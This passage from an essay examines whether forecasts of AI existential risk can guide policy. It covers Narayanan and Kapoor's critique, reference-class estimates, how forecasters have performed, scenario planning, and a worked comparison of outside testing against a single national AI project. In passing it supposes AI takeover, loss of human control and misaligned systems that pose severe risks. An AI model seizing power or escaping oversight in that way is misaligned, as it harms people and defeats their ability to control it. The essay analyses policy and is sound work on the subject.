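Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case against these probabilities in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments using such forecasts to justify restrictions, for example on companies that want to release open models, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise. They argue that those companies are entitled to an explanation, and that a forecast of 10%, for example, does not provide one.

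A forecaster could defend a probability by pointing to similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. Car insurers do this, and two reasonable sets of past accidents might give answers that differ by 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor think no past event is similar enough to the arrival of superintelligence to be useful this way.

A good theory could replace past events as the basis for a probability. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate the risk from thousands of smaller impacts and from nuclear test data, because an asteroid is a purely physical system. We have no comparable theory for predicting whether people will lose control of AI. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that getting even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which would increase the risk if there is one.

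The remaining defence of giving probabilities is a forecaster's good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a number below 1%. This forecaster would give a one-in-a-million danger a probability of 1%, but few events are that rare, so the two would have almost the same score. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

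These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a chance below 1%. If both answered the same questions, all about such rare events, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the more sensitive rule. That is still a lot of questions to wait for, and someone who was good at predicting dam failures might not be good at predicting AI.

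Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

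Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that numbers communicate much. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replies that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but that is also a forecast with no reference class or track record. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asks whether those policies should also help if the risk is high. This reply shows that refusing to give a number is no reason to prefer light regulation. It does not answer the complaint that governments owe people an explanation, but a government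 could explain the steps of its argument and the evidence for each, as Carlsmith does.

### Attempts to find a reference class

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to find reference classes despite the difficulty. The table gives some of the rates at which comparable things have caused, or might cause, extinction or serious failure. The averages give more weight to the better evidence.

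| Comparison | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species driven extinct by a newly intelligent species | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Extinction from an invention that seemed threatening | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | Near 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Extinction caused by an AI system of the time | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from other suggested threats, such as asteroids | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |

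Combining the classes in different ways gave a chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff also estimated that AI would control between 5% and 60% of humanity's present resources. By this method, losing power to AI looks considerably more likely than extinction.

The figure for inventions depends heavily on the starting assumption. No invention has yet caused human extinction, but the chance that the next one will is not zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical rule that, after *n* inventions without an extinction, gives the next one a chance of 0.5/(*n* + 1). With 20 past inventions, that is 2.4%. Another common rule, 1/(*n* + 2), gives 4.5%. The count of past inventions also depends on a judgment about which ones seemed threatening at the time.

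Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep choosing the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones people must rely on to reach a high or low number. Someone who thinks mainly of what humans did to mammoths will worry much more than someone who thinks of asteroids. This is a good reply to the claim that we can learn nothing from past events. But the highest average in the table is more than a thousand times the lowest, so the method works better for showing that the risk isn't negligible than for choosing between 1% and 10%.

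### How forecasters have done so far

People can check forecasts about the near future, unlike forecasts of extinction. Epoch AI checked the forecasts that 421 people had made in a survey about AI in 2025. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and unusually worried about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
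|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real software problems fixed | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking-competition tasks solved | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most of the benchmark results well, but were less accurate about what AI would do in the world. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. That single miss is weak evidence of bad judgement, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

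People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Their results therefore could not show whose long-run view was better, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about track records.

A longer test comes from the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave a much lower chance of AI-caused extinction than AI experts did. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The institute's report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall.

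On AI, the superforecasters seem to have done worse than the experts. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, they gave an average chance of 9.7% to the AI advances that happened, and the experts gave 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who took the tournament's extinction estimates seriously to trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, and this result weakens that advice. It does not show that the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction was too low, because AI could improve faster than expected and still be safe.

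Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have a poor record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, cites a study of 95 such predictions in which experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' or from earlier ones that had failed. People have also tended to put the date 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were asked. Sarma and colleagues still take the recent shift towards earlier dates seriously, because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it, but they put much less trust in any particular year.

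Survey results are harder to interpret because answers depend on how the question is worded. The dates respondents gave for "every task" and "every occupation" are 69 years apart, and Sarma and colleagues report that rephrasing a question about the same milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

Even careful organisations can misread the answers to their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asked members what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the predicted share of the panel choosing an option is different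 from the probability of that outcome.

Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would give the same answer, 23%, as someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid". The institute corrected its report, but no correction can recover probabilities that the survey did not ask for. According to the critique, even the "slow" scenario also describes AI close to human level, so the panel could not choose a really slow future.

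### Ranges, conditions and scenarios

Forecasters can be more honest about uncertainty by giving a range. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* treats the probabilities in an argument like Carlsmith's as uncertain by several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, but he thinks averages are misleading here and prefers to say the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

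An average probability can hide a wide spread of estimates. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1%, and puts the other 10% on a risk of 30%, has an average of about 3%, which is far from both. For a choice they must make today, the average is still the right number to use. But if they can wait, the gap is a reason to find out first which estimate is right.

Forecasters can also estimate how the risk would change under a particular policy. Sarma and colleagues note that a government that learns an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether its own actions would make the event less likely. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how quickly AI would improve under different levels of investment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* takes a step toward this by asking LEAP members how likely various harms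 are at different speeds of AI progress.

Conditional questions also deal with a problem that another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises. We can ask how likely an asteroid impact is if nobody tries to stop it, but AI has no clear equivalent of doing nothing, because companies make their AI more controllable anyway to sell it. A person who gives a 10% chance of doom might assume that companies will try hard to make AI controllable or that they will barely try, and that assumption could matter more than the number.

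Forecasts may change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving, then became a target chip makers felt they had to meet. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive soon could attract money and bring it closer, or it could provoke the kind of resistance Jedlička expects. It therefore helps to know whether a forecaster has allowed for people's reactions.

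Governments can also plan for several futures without giving any of them a probability. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five, from Slow Burn, in which progress slows and AI causes little disruption, to Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at nearly every intellectual task and misaligned systems pose severe risks. Officials can ask how a policy on jobs or security would perform in each. The report treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside its scope and argues that calculating probabilities cannot remove this kind of uncertainty.

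The office still makes some judgements of likelihood. To make the original set, it combined the extremes of five uncertainties into 32 possible futures, removed the implausible ones to leave 13, and had experts vote for the five most varied and informative. Calling a future implausible amounts to giving it a low probability. The new report also says that AI "will likely operate even more autonomously" by 2030. Leaving out probabilities may also lead readers to treat all five scenarios as equally likely or plan for the one they find most comfortable.

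Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts mainly to decide which scenarios to prepare for. Armed forces plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Like Buterin, Sarma and colleagues want people to agree in advance on signs that they should change plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's own estimates suggest it may not be far from that point. But no government can prepare fully for everything, and when it has to choose between two expensive plans, it needs some idea of which danger is more likely.

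### When the exact numbers matter

Two invented policies show when exact probabilities matter. Under the first, outsiders test every advanced AI, which cuts the chance of an AI takeover by a quarter but does not change the chance that a small group rules permanently. Under the second, the government merges all advanced AI work into a single national project with strict safety rules, which halves the chance of a takeover but makes permanent rule by a small group one and a half times as likely. For simplicity, the example assumes that the two disasters are equally bad and cannot both happen. The last three columns give the total chance of disaster.

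| Chance of AI takeover | Chance of rule by a small group | No new policy | Outside testing | Single project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 12% | 11.5% | 16% |
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| 5% | 1% | 6% | 4.75% | 4% |
| 50% | 10% | 60% | 47.5% | 40% |

Outside testing does better than no new policy in every row, so a government can adopt it without deciding which row is right. Even if testing did as much harm as raising the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth having whenever the chance of a takeover was above 0.4%. With that much harm, people who put the chance of a takeover at 5% or 50% would still have reason to support testing, but people who put it at 0.1% would not.

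Choosing between testing and the single project is harder. The project is better only if a takeover is more than twice as likely as rule by a small group. Both probabilities are ten times higher in one of the last two rows than in the other, but the project is better in both rows because the ratio is the same. People have argued much more about the probability of a takeover than about the probability of rule by a small group.

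Using a set of probabilities does not always avoid the argument either. Suppose a government thinks any of the four rows might be right and wants to minimize how far its policy could fall behind the best choice. The single project is at most 4.5 percentage points worse than testing (in the first row), while testing is up to 7.5 points worse than the project (in the last), so the government picks the project. If it decides that a 50% chance of takeover is absurd and removes the last row, testing is at most 0.75 points worse, so the government picks testing instead.
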